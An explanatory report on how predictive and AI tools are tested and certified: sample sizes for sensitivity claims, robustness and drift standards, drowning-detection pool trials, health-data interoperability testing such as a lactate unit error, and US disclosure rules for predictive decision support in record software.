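The tester has to choose a row before the test starts. Planning for 299 events and then extending the test to 473 after one miss gives the tool two chances to pass, which lowers the confidence below 95%.

Good tools also often fail the shortest test, which requires detecting 299 events without a miss. A tool with a true sensitivity of 99.5% has only a 22% chance of passing it, compared with 39% for a test of 628 events with two misses allowed. To pass the shortest test four times out of five, a tool would need a sensitivity of about 99.93%. Failing such a test may therefore mean only that the test was too short to prove the claim.

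Finding the events is usually the most expensive part of a test. If 2% of patients develop the condition, the tester needs about 15,000 patients to collect 299 cases. The cases also have to be independent. Three hundred video frames of one incident count as one event. Patients from a single ward share nurses, monitors and a laboratory, so the tester learns less about other hospitals from 300 of them than from 300 patients across 30 hospitals.

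### One hundred cameras for a year

Continuous video doesn't divide naturally into cases without an event, so the tester counts a camera's false alarms per hour instead. If false alarms occur independently at a constant rate r, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT). This is 5% when rT is about 3, so after T hours without a false alarm, the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate is about 3/T.

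A school district that runs 100 gun-detection cameras all year accumulates 876,000 camera-hours. At one false alarm per 1,000 camera-hours, it would get about 876 false alarms a year, or more than two a day. To show that the rate is below that level, the vendor needs about 3,000 camera-hours without a false alarm, which 100 cameras can record in 30 hours.

The district might want no more than one false alarm a year across the whole system. Showing this rate would take about 2.6 million camera-hours without a false alarm, or three years with all 100 cameras running. No buyer will wait that long, so the vendor has to combine data from many customers. The combined figure is useful to the district only if the other customers' cameras, lighting and crowds resemble its own.

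The calculation also assumes that one hour is much like another. A 30-hour test that starts on a Friday evening covers mostly empty corridors. Low winter sun may set off several cameras at once, which breaks the assumption of independence. A better test would spread the 3,000 hours over different seasons and times of day, with students in the building. The vendor must also use the same software version and alert threshold as in the sensitivity test, because otherwise a detector set never to raise an alarm would pass the false-alarm test.

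### Stressing the inputs

Ordinary test data may contain few of the conditions that make a tool fail, so the tester has to create some. The draft of 24029-3 describes several ways of scoring the results. In a performance-drop test, the tester applies the same measure to normal and disturbed data and compares the difference with a preset limit. A response test counts how often the output changes when it shouldn't. A third method, from reliability engineering, estimates the probability of a rare failure by sampling many possible inputs, concentrating on regions where failures are likely.

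If the sepsis alert catches 90% of cases with complete records but 82% when a tenth of the laboratory results are missing, the drop is eight percentage points, and the tool fails if the limit is five. The draft requires testers to examine disturbances separately where possible and then in meaningful combinations, since a tool might work with missing results or with late results but not with both at once. It also requires them to consider the hardware, because a developer who moves a neural network to a cheaper chip may have to reduce its numerical precision, which can change its outputs.

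The earlier parts of the 24029 series are already in force. Part 1, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), gives an overview of methods. Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), covers formal methods, which can prove mathematically that no input within a defined range will change the output in a forbidden way. Statistical tests can explore a wider range of inputs but can't prove that failures are absent. The series covers only neural networks, so it doesn't apply to a sepsis score built from decision trees.

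The 42119 series deals with AI testing more generally. A final draft of its third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), covers formal methods, simulation and evaluation as complements to testing, and has an annex on measuring calibration error. Simulation is useful where a physical test would be dangerous or impractical, as with a gearbox that breaks apart in flight. The draft went back to its committee in October 2025. ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body, published a report on testing machine-learning systems, TR 103 910, in February 2025. KIOS, a research centre at the University of Cyprus, says it covers test types, the items to test, quality criteria and how to fit testing into a system's life cycle. KIOS lists the report as not harmonised, so following it creates no presumption of conformity with EU law.

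A certifier could assemble a decent test plan from these documents but would still have to decide how many septic patients an alert may miss. TS 4213 covers only classification for now. Its draft successor, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2026), also covers tools that predict a quantity, such as the hours left before a gearbox fails.

### Testing for drift

Drift is a change in a tool's performance after release, caused by changes in the data, the users or the surroundings. The draft of 24029-3 tells organisations to collect representative data regularly while the tool is in use and to apply the same pass marks as before release. Riskier uses need more frequent checks. If the tool keeps learning, the tester has to measure each updated version on both the old data and the new, because an update can improve performance on this year's patients while worsening it on patients like last year's.

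A single ward can take months to collect enough cases to check a tool's sensitivity. A ward with two septic patients a week needs more than three months to collect 29 cases. If sensitivity drops sharply in January, a check based on those cases may not reveal it until spring. A hospital can pool cases from several wards to get a result sooner, but it may then miss a fault that affects only one ward.

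Missed cases are harder to count than false alerts. Every alert leaves a record to review, but a miss leaves none unless staff examine patients the tool did not flag. Early treatment can also make a correct alert look false. If a nurse responds to the alert and the patient never develops full sepsis, a simple comparison with the final diagnosis counts it as a false alert.

Hospitals can watch for quicker signs of change, such as a rise in alerts per day or a shift in recorded blood pressures, but these signs don't show whether the alert has become less accurate. Change can also make the correct answer uncertain. In an example from the draft of 42119-3, developers tested driverless cars on roads full of human drivers. As more driverless cars join those roads, it becomes harder to know in advance what a car should do in a given test.

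### Dropping a dummy into a pool

Drowning detection is an unusually clear test case because the standards specify physical objects, places and times. ISO 20380 covers public pools of at least 150 square metres. A newer draft, ISO 20288, published as *Public swimming pools* (2026), covers people who are in trouble but haven't yet come to rest on the bottom. F3698, from the American standards organisation ASTM International, covers home pools.

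| | ISO 20380 | Draft ISO 20288 | ASTM F3698 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system must recognise | A still body or object on the pool floor | Struggling under water, sinking without a struggle, or floating face down | A person drowning or showing drowning behaviour |
| Test object | Dummy 65–100 cm long, weighing 4–10 kg | Trained person or lifelike dummy | Not in the public summary |
| Trials | One per grid cell: 54 in a 25 × 17 m pool | One per 4 × 4 m cell: 24 in a 25 × 15 m pool | Not in the public summary |
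| Time limit | Fixed alarm time of up to 15 seconds, with 2 seconds' tolerance | 30 or 45 seconds, with 5 seconds' tolerance | 30 seconds |
| Pass mark | 80% | 80% overall and 60% for each behaviour | Not in the public summary |
| False alarms allowed per pool | 5 a day on average | 15 a day on average | Not in the public summary |

The British fitness-industry body ukactive, which carried out independent tests in 2019, describes the ISO 20380 procedure in *Drowning Detection Systems* (2021). Testers divide an empty pool into a grid and dress the dummy in a dark one-piece swimsuit. They lower it to the floor in each cell and start a stopwatch when it stops moving. An alarm counts if it comes within two seconds of the system's fixed alarm time. In a separate check, a swimmer stands still for up to 40 seconds in each of five shallow positions, and the system may raise the alarm for no more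 than two of them.

In a pool with 54 cells, a system passes if it finds the dummy in at least 44 of the 54 drops. Even if the drops were a random sample of accidents, a tester who saw 44 successes could be 95% confident only that the system finds at least about 71% of such dummies. The supplier runs the first test itself. After that, staff repeat the full test every six months and drop the dummy at one random position each morning.

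ISO 20380 defines false alarms in a way that favours the supplier. It counts as a detection any recognition of a stationary solid mass on the pool floor, "such as a person or object". An alarm set off by a diving weight is therefore a correct detection, though a lifeguard may consider it false. The standard allows five false alarms a day, not counting those during sessions such as aqua-aerobics. A pool could have about 1,800 false alarms a year and still comply. At that rate, if it has a real emergency only once in several years, almost every alarm will be false.

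The draft of ISO 20288 defines a swimmer as sinking without a struggle if they stay under water for 30 seconds and drift less than four metres. It defines a swimmer as struggling if they stay within two metres and go under at least three times in 45 seconds, spending at least 20 seconds under water in total. If a system passes in a standard test pool, the supplier may test only a sample of positions where it is installed.

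These behaviours are closer to real drowning than a dummy on the floor, but the draft calls for few trials of each. With 24 cells and the recommended equal split, each behaviour gets eight trials. A system could miss three of the eight struggling swimmers and still pass if it missed no more than one of the other 16. From five successes in eight, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate is at least 29%. The draft strictly requires just one trial of each behaviour, which would provide even weaker evidence. The December 2025 text left some details open, including whether an inactive swimmer should stay at the surface for 30 or 45 seconds.

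ASTM's specification has the least public detail. DIN Media's *Standard Specification for Computer-vision Drowning Detection Systems for Residential Swimming Pools* (2024), a sales page for the four-page document, gives the 30-second limit for raising an alarm and the requirement that the device tell users when visibility is low. A parent comparing products would have to buy the document to learn how a manufacturer proves that its system meets the limit. In an article for ASTM, Daley (2024) writes that a child can drown in 20 seconds, which is shorter than the limit, but gives no source for that figure. The article also recommends supervision and fencing, which no detection system replaces.

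### What a dummy shows about swimmers

ukactive tested four systems, one from each of the main manufacturers, in four 25-metre pools. In empty pools, an alarm came within the two-second window in only 46% of the 192 drops. The best system managed 60%, so none of the four reached the 80% pass mark. Within 30 seconds, however, the systems found the dummy in 161 of the 192 drops, or 84%.

Most of the gap came from alarms that sounded too early, which poses little danger to a swimmer. The timing was also uncertain, since a person had to judge by eye when the dummy stopped moving. ukactive reports that one company testing against the standard ignores the window for this reason. But timing doesn't explain the whole gap. The share of still dummies detected within 30 seconds ranged from 100% in one pool to 62% in another, and the 62% result, from an empty pool, fails the standard under any interpretation.

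ukactive then repeated a shorter version of the test with at least ten swimmers in each pool. The share of dummies found within 30 seconds hardly changed, at 82%. But the share found within 15 seconds fell from 70% to 41%, and one system found fewer than half of the dummies even in 30 seconds. In the corners of the pools, the four systems together found nine of 16. The test in ISO 20380 wouldn't reveal the effect of swimmers, because it requires an empty pool and makes a test in normal operation optional.

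The shape of the dummy seems to have mattered less. ukactive tested the systems with a lifelike dummy the size of an eight-year-old, using light and dark skin tones and light and dark swimming trunks. The systems found it within 30 seconds in 85% of drops. The four combinations ranged from 81% to 90% with no clear pattern. Each combination had 48 drops, which gives a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a real difference between skin tones.

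A 2019 German guideline, which ukactive also describes, sets test conditions closer to real use. It emphasises testing while swimmers are in the pool, using an adult volunteer or a dummy with movable limbs, dressed in swimwear that contrasts as little as possible with the pool. The pass mark is 90%, and any alarm during the false-alarm check means the system fails. But the guideline allows a longer detection time, on the grounds that software needs more time to analyse a busy pool.

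A dummy test is more informative when a system fails it. A system that can't find a motionless dummy in clear, empty water probably won't find a child among swimmers either. A pass shows that the cameras cover the floor and the alarm works, but the estimate of sensitivity applies only to dummies. Extending it to people assumes that they look and behave like dummies to the software. Real drownings are too rare to check this assumption with the 29 or 299 cases that the calculation requires. One manufacturer claims about 30 rescues, but nobody can calculate its system's sensitivity without knowing how many incidents it missed.

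The standard requires pool staff to record their daily and six-monthly tests. ukactive planned to analyse those records for drift in performance over time, but had to drop the idea because too few were available.

### Vague standards and specific claims

The EU's AI Act requires appropriate levels of accuracy and robustness but gives no figure for either. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue that the standards meant to supply the detail are too general to do so. They point out that Part 1 of the 24029 series describes robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances", which no tool can do. A provider has to settle "robustness of what" and "robustness to what" before it can test for robustness.

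One reliability test won't suit every tool. A filter that selects safe videos for children should let very few harmful ones through, even if it also rejects some harmless ones. A shop that wants to catch most shoplifters may accept more false alerts, so it could tolerate a fall in precision that would be serious for the filter. Tools also face different disturbances. The designers of a driverless car have to worry about deliberate tampering with its inputs, but an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus may not.

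Tamponi and colleagues propose keeping general standards for shared terms and principles and adding standards for particular fields, supported by a regularly updated collection of tests and benchmarks. They wrote before the December 2025 draft of 24029-3 and doubted that it would be specific enough. The draft partly confirms their doubts. It gives a workable procedure and requires users to justify their pass marks, but a supplier with a weak tool can still justify a low pass mark.

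Standards for particular fields can be detailed and still omit important conditions. ISO 20380 specifies the weight of the dummy and the colour of the swimsuit, but a supplier can follow it exactly without learning whether the system detects a swimmer floating face down or how well it works in a crowded pool.

Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, propose that the auditor should begin with an explicit claim and then judge whether the evidence supports it. They reject a single fixed procedure because the claim, the system and the evidence differ from one audit to the next. For example, a supplier might claim that an image classifier keeps a stated minimum accuracy when the images contain a stated amount of random noise. Passing that test is not evidence of how the classifier handles fog or blur, which need separate claims. The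 strength of the conclusion also depends on the auditor's access, since some auditors can only query the system, while others can inspect the model's internal workings or the developer's records.

Owotogbe and colleagues drew 43 requirements for such audits from 74 publications and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. About 81% of the ratings expressed agreement. The practitioners' comments led to one more requirement, on components that outside companies control, which matters for a sepsis alert that relies on another firm's record software. The ratings show support for the list, but it is unknown whether audits based on it catch unreliable tools. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't tried it in real audits.

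Starting from a claim is the better approach, provided the supplier doesn't choose the claim alone. A supplier could claim that its system detects a still dummy in an empty pool, prove it honestly and receive a favourable audit. A pool operator or scheme owner would be more likely to ask that the system detect at least 90% of motionless swimmers, at the surface or on the floor, within 30 seconds during a public session. To support that claim at 95% confidence, the tester would need 29 trials without a miss, using volunteers or lifelike dummies, which is one more than the 28 positions ukactive used in each pool when swimmers were present.

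## How interoperability is tested

A sepsis alert can pass every reliability test and still fail in a hospital because it misreads data from the hospital's record software. Interoperability is the ability of systems from different makers to exchange data and use it with the same meaning. It has three levels.

| Level | When it works | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The message arrives and the receiver can parse it (split it into usable parts) | The alert receives a blood test result and finds the number in it | The alert receives nothing, as if nobody had tested the patient |
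| The content means the same to both systems | Both treat the number as milligrams per decilitre | The alert treats it as millimoles per litre |
| The receiver acts on it correctly | The alert updates the patient's risk and notifies the nurse on duty | The alert updates the wrong patient's risk or notifies a nurse who has gone home |

Engineers have the most experience with testing whether messages arrive and parse. *Achieving Technical Interoperability* (van der Veer and Wiles, 2008), a white paper for the standards body ETSI, covers only connections and data formats. It leaves out shared meaning, which it associates with how people interpret the content. That was reasonable for telephone networks, but a predictive tool usually takes in a number before anyone has looked at it, so a misunderstanding about what the number means carries directly into the prediction.

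Interoperability is also different from portability of the model file. A developer can save a trained model in a common format such as ONNX and run it in other software. If a hospital moves the model to a new server, the same inputs should give almost exactly the same outputs, but the new server may still supply lactate in the wrong unit. A model that runs only on its maker's computers can still exchange data well with a hospital's records.

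### One product against a specification, or two products together

A conformance test checks one product against a written specification. ETSI's *Conformance Testing* describes a dedicated test system that controls the exchange and observes every message the product sends. The tester can send invalid messages to see how the product handles them, which is hard to arrange with two ordinary products.

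An interoperability test connects at least two real products and checks whether they do what the user wants. ETSI's *Interoperability Testing* gives a 20-step example in which one telephone user transfers a call to another. While the user making the transfer speaks privately to the recipient, the original caller should hear neither of them. After the transfer, the caller and the recipient should hear each other. The testers learn whether the transfer works, but they see little of the messages behind it, so they may not know which product is at fault if it fails.

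Two products can each pass a conformance test and still fail to work together. For example, a specification might let the sender give a unit of measurement either as a standard code or as ordinary text. If the record software sends text and the sepsis alert reads only codes, both follow the specification, but the alert ends up with a number and no unit. According to van der Veer and Wiles, the biggest single cause of such failures is that developers have to make critical design decisions without enough information, and unclear standards with poorly specified options can contribute to this.

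Testing every pair of products would be better, but there are too many pairs. With 20 record systems and 30 predictive tools, testers would need 600 interoperability tests, compared with 50 conformance tests. They would have to repeat 30 interoperability tests whenever one record system changed. A successful test of one pair also doesn't guarantee that either product will work with anything else. Many certification schemes therefore require conformance first and then test a limited number of combinations.

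Very thorough conformance testing can be enough to ensure interoperability across a narrow interface. By 2008, ETSI had developed about 1,000 test cases for third-generation mobile phones, which took about 90 person-months of work a year. Van der Veer and Wiles report that, in practice, this guaranteed that phones worked over the radio link. A test of record software is unlikely to give hospital buyers the same assurance, because hospitals use different laboratory equipment and local codes that the tester never sees.

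### Testing a health data interface

Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR) is a standard for exchanging health data, published by the standards organisation HL7. It divides a patient's record into "resources", such as one for the patient's details and one for each laboratory result. FHIR leaves many details optional, so countries add their own rules. In the United States, the federal United States Core Data for Interoperability (USCDI) lists the required data elements, and HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide* specifies how to express them in FHIR.

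Under that guide, a laboratory result must have a status, a category, a patient and, if available, a code from the LOINC system that identifies the test. Systems must also "support" several other elements, including the time of the measurement, the result and, for numeric results, a unit from a standard list called UCUM. This requirement is weaker, because the software must be able to send a unit but a particular result can lack one.

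Predictive tools often use these elements as inputs. Before the 2026 changes to the certification programme, ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024) required certified record software to let hospitals activate predictive tools that used any data on the USCDI list.

The official test kit checks the record software's application programming interface (API), the channel through which other programs request data. According to ONC's *(g)(10) Standardized API Test Kit*, the kit imitates a real program that wants to read patients' records. A test goes roughly as follows:

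1. The developer prepares a test patient. Instructions from the vendor Health Samurai, written for an earlier version of the kit, call for a record containing all the USCDI data elements.
2. The tester selects the approved version of each standard and starts a session.
3. The kit logs in with full access and then with limited access. It also makes invalid requests, which the software should refuse.
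4. The kit asks what the software can do, then runs the required searches for each type of resource.
5. The kit checks the format of what comes back, looks for the "must support" elements and follows references from one resource to another.
6. The kit requests a bulk export covering several patients.

The testing laboratory sees which checks the software passed and can examine the messages behind a failure. It doesn't see the sepsis alert, which the test kit replaces, or the hospital's own data. ONC supplies the kit with a simulated API that can pass every test even though it isn't connected to a hospital. Developers find the simulation useful for learning the tests, but its ability to pass also means that a perfect score doesn't show whether a clinical laboratory's results reach the record correctly.

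The result also depends on the version of the kit, which ONC updates monthly. *Releases* warned that systems that had passed the previous version could fail after one update, which replaced the component that checks formats. ONC's 2024 guide separately required real-world testing of software certified for decision support. A developer could complete such testing by measuring only whether messages arrived, without discovering that a tool was misreading their content.

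### A lactate result without its unit

Lactate is a substance in the blood that often rises in severe sepsis. Some laboratories report it in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) and others in millimoles per litre (mmol/L). One millimole of lactate weighs about 90 milligrams, so 1 mmol/L is about 9 mg/dL:

18 mg/dL ÷ 9 = 2 mmol/L.

Suppose a sepsis alert uses lactate values in mmol/L and notifies a nurse when lactate exceeds 4. A patient's result is 18 mg/dL, which is about 2 mmol/L. If the unit is lost in transmission and the 18 is processed as mmol/L, the value is nine times too high and the nurse gets a false alert. The model is unchanged and would have handled the correct value properly.

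A format check may not catch a missing unit. US Core requires coded units to come from UCUM, and HL7 also expresses this rule as a formula that software can check. A result satisfies the formula if it names UCUM as its unit system or names no unit system. A result of "18" with no unit therefore passes this check, though another might reject it.

| Test | Would it catch the error? |
|---|---|
| Measuring the model's accuracy on prepared data | No, if the researchers had already converted the units |
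| Official FHIR test of the record software | Only if the fault affects the test patient's results |
| Sending the alert a result with no unit | It would reveal whether the alert rejects the result or guesses |
| Rejecting impossible values | Probably not, because very sick patients can have 18 mmol/L |
| Following a known result from the laboratory to the alert | Yes |

Hospital staff run the last interoperability test on their own equipment. They enter a lactate result of 18 mg/dL for a fictitious patient in the laboratory system, then check that the alert reads it as 2 mmol/L and does not go off. They should do this for every source of lactate results, since a blood-gas machine in intensive care may use a different unit from the central laboratory. They should repeat the test when anyone changes the laboratory system, the record software or the alert.

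The opposite mistake, reading mmol/L as mg/dL, is more dangerous. Suppose the alert expects mg/dL and a patient has a lactate of 5 mmol/L, or 45 mg/dL. If the unit is lost, the alert reads 5 mg/dL, which is about 0.6 mmol/L, and may miss the patient. Misreading mg/dL as mmol/L would probably set off so many alerts that staff would notice within a day, but they are much less likely to notice missing alerts. The hospital therefore has to test with a dangerously high result as well as a normal one.

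### Cameras that makers test themselves

A school that connects gun-detection software to its cameras needs the two to work together. ONVIF, an industry organisation, publishes specifications for exchanging video and related data between cameras and other security products. A maker declares that its product conforms to a "profile", a fixed set of features. Profile M, for example, covers the data that analytics software produces, such as the type and position of an object in the picture.

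ONVIF offers no testing service. Under rules it updated in April (ONVIF, 2026), the maker runs the official test tool, signs the declaration the tool generates and submits it for listing. ONVIF calls a pass "necessary but not sufficient" because the tool covers only part of the specification. ONVIF can ask for evidence and remove a product from its list, but it accepts no liability for the performance or quality of products that claim conformance.

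Software that receives data from cameras gets a somewhat broader test. Its maker normally needs recorded exchanges with at least three listed devices, and a maker with only one or two gets a temporary one-year declaration. ONVIF also organises "plugfests", where developers connect their products and look for faults, but attendance is voluntary.

A declaration can cover up to nine related products in addition to the one the maker tested. They must have the same software and image sensor, but they can have different fixed lenses. This makes sense for a test of data exchange, because a lens doesn't affect the format of a message, but changing the lens can easily affect gun detection, since a wide-angle lens makes a distant gun smaller in the picture. A school could replace one camera with another from the same ONVIF family and get a less sensitive detector.

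Ordinary declarations never expire, but makers have to verify conformance for every generally available software release. It is unclear how many do. In a discussion on the video surveillance site IPVM (2018), a user reported that several listed cameras had failed mandatory tests. When IPVM's John Honovich then asked ONVIF about retesting, it confirmed that new software technically required a new declaration, but had not yet shown how it enforced this. One user's tests can't show how common the problem was, and ONVIF has since added a procedure for handling improper claims.

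### Industrial equipment that a laboratory tests

OPC UA is a standard for exchanging data between industrial machines and software, such as a gearbox's sensors and the program that monitors them. Makers can test their own products with the OPC Foundation's tools, and the Foundation also offers certification by accredited laboratories. These are in Göppingen, Germany, and Beijing, according to the Foundation's *How to Certify*.

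The laboratory tests whether a product conforms to the specification. According to the OPC Foundation's *OPC Compliance & Certification*, it also connects the product to other products, interrupts communications to see whether the product recovers, puts it under heavy load, and checks its documentation. The OPC Foundation's *Schedule Testing* says the laboratory keeps a growing collection of products from different manufacturers to test against.

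| | ONVIF | OPC UA laboratory certification |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the tests | The maker | An accredited laboratory |
| Other makers' products | Recorded exchanges, for receiving software only | Direct tests with products in the laboratory |
| Faults and heavy load | The tool doesn't cover every possible fault | The laboratory tests both |
| Accuracy of predictions | Outside the scheme | Outside the scheme |

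Laboratory testing is not very expensive. The OPC Foundation's *Overview & Benefits* lists a price of €900 a day for corporate members and says that testing a server, the software that supplies data, usually takes three to seven days. That comes to €2,700 to €6,300. Testing a client, the software that requests data, takes five to ten days because more of it is manual, so it costs €4,500 to €9,000. Companies with the cheaper "logo" membership pay double.

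The Foundation won't certify a software toolkit directly, because the customer who builds a product with it has to write much of the code that handles data, events and security. The laboratory can certify a sample application supplied with the toolkit, but any product a customer builds still needs its own tests. Buyers of predictive tools should be equally careful when a vendor says its alert is "built on" certified components.

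OPC UA certification is better evidence of interoperability than an ONVIF declaration because an outside laboratory runs the tests and uses other makers' products. But the "proven reliability" that the Foundation advertises concerns how the product handles data and communications, not its predictions.

### From vibration to maintenance advice

Several programs may process the data between a sensor reading and a maintenance recommendation. ISO 13374 is a series of standards for this software, which engineers call condition monitoring software. Its second part, *Condition monitoring and diagnostics of machines* (2007), divides the processing into six blocks. The table applies these blocks to a gearbox, using the short descriptions in *A Survey of Predictive Maintenance* (2019).

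| Block | Work on a gearbox |
|---|---|
| Data acquisition | Records vibration, with the time and a mark for data quality |
| Data manipulation | Filters the signal and calculates its strength at each frequency |
| State detection | Compares those figures with normal limits and raises an alarm |
| Health assessment | Uses trends and maintenance history to judge whether a gear is wearing out |
| Prognostic assessment | Projects how the wear will develop |
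| Advisory generation | Recommends replacing the gear before a certain date |

ISO created the series because condition-monitoring programs needed a lot of integration work to exchange data. The series provides for standard units and time stamps, and requires the first three blocks to mark their output as good, bad or undetermined. The third part, ISO (2012), requires messages to follow a defined format and use a shared library of codes. A system that follows these rules has a good chance of avoiding the lactate problem, because both sides take their unit codes from the same library.

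The standard explicitly leaves out how errors spread from one block to the next. Suppose a badly calibrated sensor overstates vibration by 20% but marks its data "good". Even if every later block follows the standard, technicians could end up replacing a healthy gear. Somebody has to test the whole chain, as aviation authorities expect for helicopter gearboxes.

### Safer, or only easier to replace?

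The people who developed these standards mostly wanted to make components easier to replace. MIMOSA, an industry association, publishes OSA-CBM, a detailed specification that implements the six ISO blocks. According to MIMOSA's *Open System Architecture for Condition-Based Maintenance*, an industry team developed it in 2001 with partial funding from the US Navy, which was spending billions of dollars a year on maintenance and wanted interchangeable parts from competing suppliers. The page lists cost, specialisation, competition and cooperation as benefits, but not safety.

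Interoperability can improve safety indirectly by making tools easier to replace. A hospital that can connect two sepsis alerts to the same records can compare them on the same patients and keep the one that misses fewer cases, but it has to make that comparison itself. Interoperability also improves safety directly when it gets the right result to the tool in time.

Replacing a component can also make a tool less accurate. Suppose a factory installs a new data-manipulation block that filters out more noise than the old one. Its output has the correct format and unit, so the health-assessment block accepts it. But the health-assessment block learned to recognize worn gears from the old filter's output, so it may now miss early damage. The factory has to measure the accuracy of the whole chain again, even though every interface still conforms. Interoperability makes tools safer only if buyers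 repeat this measurement, which they may be tempted to skip because replacement is so easy.

Studies that measure how often faulty data mapping causes wrong predictions are hard to find. In the nearest work, the College of American Pathologists (CAP) designed a programme to assess how accurately and completely laboratories encode their results, and planned a trial with Duke University Health System's clinical laboratory, as described in CAP's *In Vitro Diagnostic (IVD) Encoded Test Result Data Validation and Quality Improvement*. Such a programme could estimate how many results have a wrong or missing code, but not how many of those errors change a prediction, because that depends on the model. For example, a sepsis alert isn't affected by a wrong code for a test it doesn't use, but a missing unit on a lactate result can reverse its output.

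A hospital could measure how data transfer affects its own alert without waiting for a larger study. It would run the same version of the model twice on a month of past patients, once with laboratory results taken directly from the source system and checked by hand, and once with the data that actually reached the alert. If a patient triggers an alert in only one run, the cause is a difference in the data, and staff can trace the laboratory result back to the point where it changed.

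## Certifying disclosure instead of performance: US health record software

From January 2025, developers of certified health record software had to disclose performance figures, but ONC set no minimum for them. A developer could disclose that its sepsis alert missed half of all septic patients and still keep its certificate.

ONC expected hospitals to judge the figures themselves. In the rule that created the requirement, ONC (2024) reasoned that hospitals with better information would choose more accurate tools. For sepsis alone, it estimated savings of up to $3 billion over ten years as hospitals moved to more sensitive models. Certification dealt only with developers' reporting, but the savings also depended on the figures being meaningful, on someone at the hospital reading them, and on the hospital being able to act on them by choosing another alert or leaving the developer's switched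 off.

The requirement reached most of the market. Record software had to meet it to qualify as a "Base EHR", which has the minimum set of functions underlying Medicare's requirement for certified software. In 2021, the year of ONC's most recent survey figures, 96% of hospitals and 78% of physicians had a certified record system.

### Which tools the criterion covered

The legal term for the tools is "predictive decision support intervention". ONC defines this as a tool that supports decision-making, relies on algorithms or models that "derive relationships from training data", and produces an output that "results in prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation, or analysis".

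Whether a tool falls within the definition usually depends on whether it was developed from training data. Suppose doctors write a rule that raises an alert whenever a patient has a fever and a fast heart rate. That rule falls outside the definition because it wasn't derived from data. If a developer instead uses data from 50,000 past patients to calculate how much weight to give each sign, the alert falls inside, although a nurse may notice no difference. The definition covers simple statistical formulas fitted to patient data as well as neural networks.

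Each developer decided whether its own tool met the definition. ONC published examples of tools that probably would or probably wouldn't meet it, but did not assess particular products. Developers had some reason to place a borderline tool outside the definition, because alerts based on written rules required fewer disclosures and no risk management.

The duties also applied only to tools that the developer "supplied" as part of its certified product. ONC interpreted "supplied" to mean that the developer had accepted responsibility for the tool, even if someone else built it.

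| How the hospital got its sepsis alert | Did the record developer have to disclose the 31 items? |
|---|---|
| The record developer built it and included it in the certified product | Yes |
| Another company built it, and the record developer included it in the certified product | Yes |
| The hospital bought it separately, and its warnings appear in the record software | No |
| The hospital built it using data from the record software | No |

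A nurse could therefore see two warnings on the same screen, one with 31 items of information behind it and one with none. The software had to have fields for information about outside tools. According to the *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health information technology association, authorised users had to be able to write and revise the entries. But the record developer didn't have to fill in those fields.

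This gap weakened ONC's case for savings. A hospital choosing between the record developer's sepsis alert and a competitor's had standard disclosures for the developer's alert but, unless it asked for more, only sales material for the competitor's. A developer could also certify its software without supplying any predictive tool, and then had nothing to disclose.

### Thirty-one items about one alert

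ONC's criterion arranges the 31 items, called source attributes, in nine groups. The entries in the last column are for an invented sepsis alert.

| Group | Items | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and output | 4 | Built and paid for by the record developer; predicts sepsis with a score from 0 to 100 |
| Purpose | 4 | Warns nurses about adults on general wards; informs their judgement and doesn't replace it |
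| Cautions | 2 | Not for children; less dependable when laboratory results are late |
| Training data | 4 | Records from three city hospitals, 2018–2021; age and sex used as inputs; few patients over 85 |
| Fairness in development | 2 | Compared missed cases by age, sex and race; retrained after finding a gap |
| External validation process | 4 | Not available |
| Performance figures | 5 | 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity on other patients from the same three hospitals; no figures from elsewhere |
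| Monitoring | 4 | Developer reviews accuracy yearly; no results from the buyer's own patients |
| Updates | 2 | Retrained every two years; faults corrected within 90 days |

This entry could satisfy the criterion even though nobody has tested the alert outside the hospitals that supplied its training data, because developers could mark external validation and performance on outside data as unavailable. That is a weakness in a certificate, but a careful buyer would still learn from seeing those fields marked unavailable. A rural hospital with many patients over 85, for example, would see that it needed to run its own trial before relying on the alert.

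The performance figures were harder to use. The criterion didn't specify how to measure a tool's "validity", so one developer could report sensitivity at the factory threshold while another reported how often its alert gives a randomly chosen septic patient a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without sepsis. Researchers often use the second figure, but a hospital can't use it to work out how many cases the alert will miss or how many false alerts nurses will get. A hospital with both disclosures couldn't tell which alert was better.

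The developer also had to analyse each tool it supplied for risks to reliability, robustness, safety and five other characteristics, take steps to reduce those risks, and control how it acquired and used data. It had to publish a summary of these practices and keep the summary and the source attributes up to date. The criterion didn't define an acceptable level of risk, so a developer that knew its alert missed many patients after surgery could record the problem, warn users and keep selling the alert.

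### What the laboratory could check

Under the criterion, testing laboratories checked what the software allowed an authorised user to do, such as activate a predictive tool, open its 31 entries and change them. They didn't need a real sepsis alert for this, and there might not have been one to test, since developers could certify without supplying one. The criterion didn't require laboratories to run a tool on patients' records and count the cases it missed.

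For everything else, hospitals depended on the developer's word. The developer classified the tool, supplied the performance figures and carried out the risk analysis. It also attested to ONC twice a year that it was meeting its continuing duties. A false figure might have put the certificate at risk, but only if someone discovered that it was false.

The security criteria in ONC's certification programme required software only to demonstrate functions such as basic authentication and access based on a user's role. ONC says many people "overinterpreted" these criteria. Some expected certified software to have undergone penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in. If buyers misread the certificate on security, which has its own criteria and tests, they could just as easily assume that someone had tested a sepsis alert inside a certified product.

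### From 34 criteria to 14

On 29 December 2025, less than a year after the disclosures began, ONC proposed to abandon them. The proposal was part of a much larger plan to cut the certification programme. ONC linked that plan to President Trump's orders on deregulation and also cited a January 2025 order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI.

| | December 2025 proposal | October 2026 final rule |
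|---|---|---|
| Criteria removed, out of 60 | 34 | 14 |
| Criteria revised | 7 | 7 |
| Criteria left unchanged | 19 | 39 |
| Disclosure and risk management for predictive tools | Ended | Ended |
| Estimated savings | $1.53 billion | $1.55 billion |

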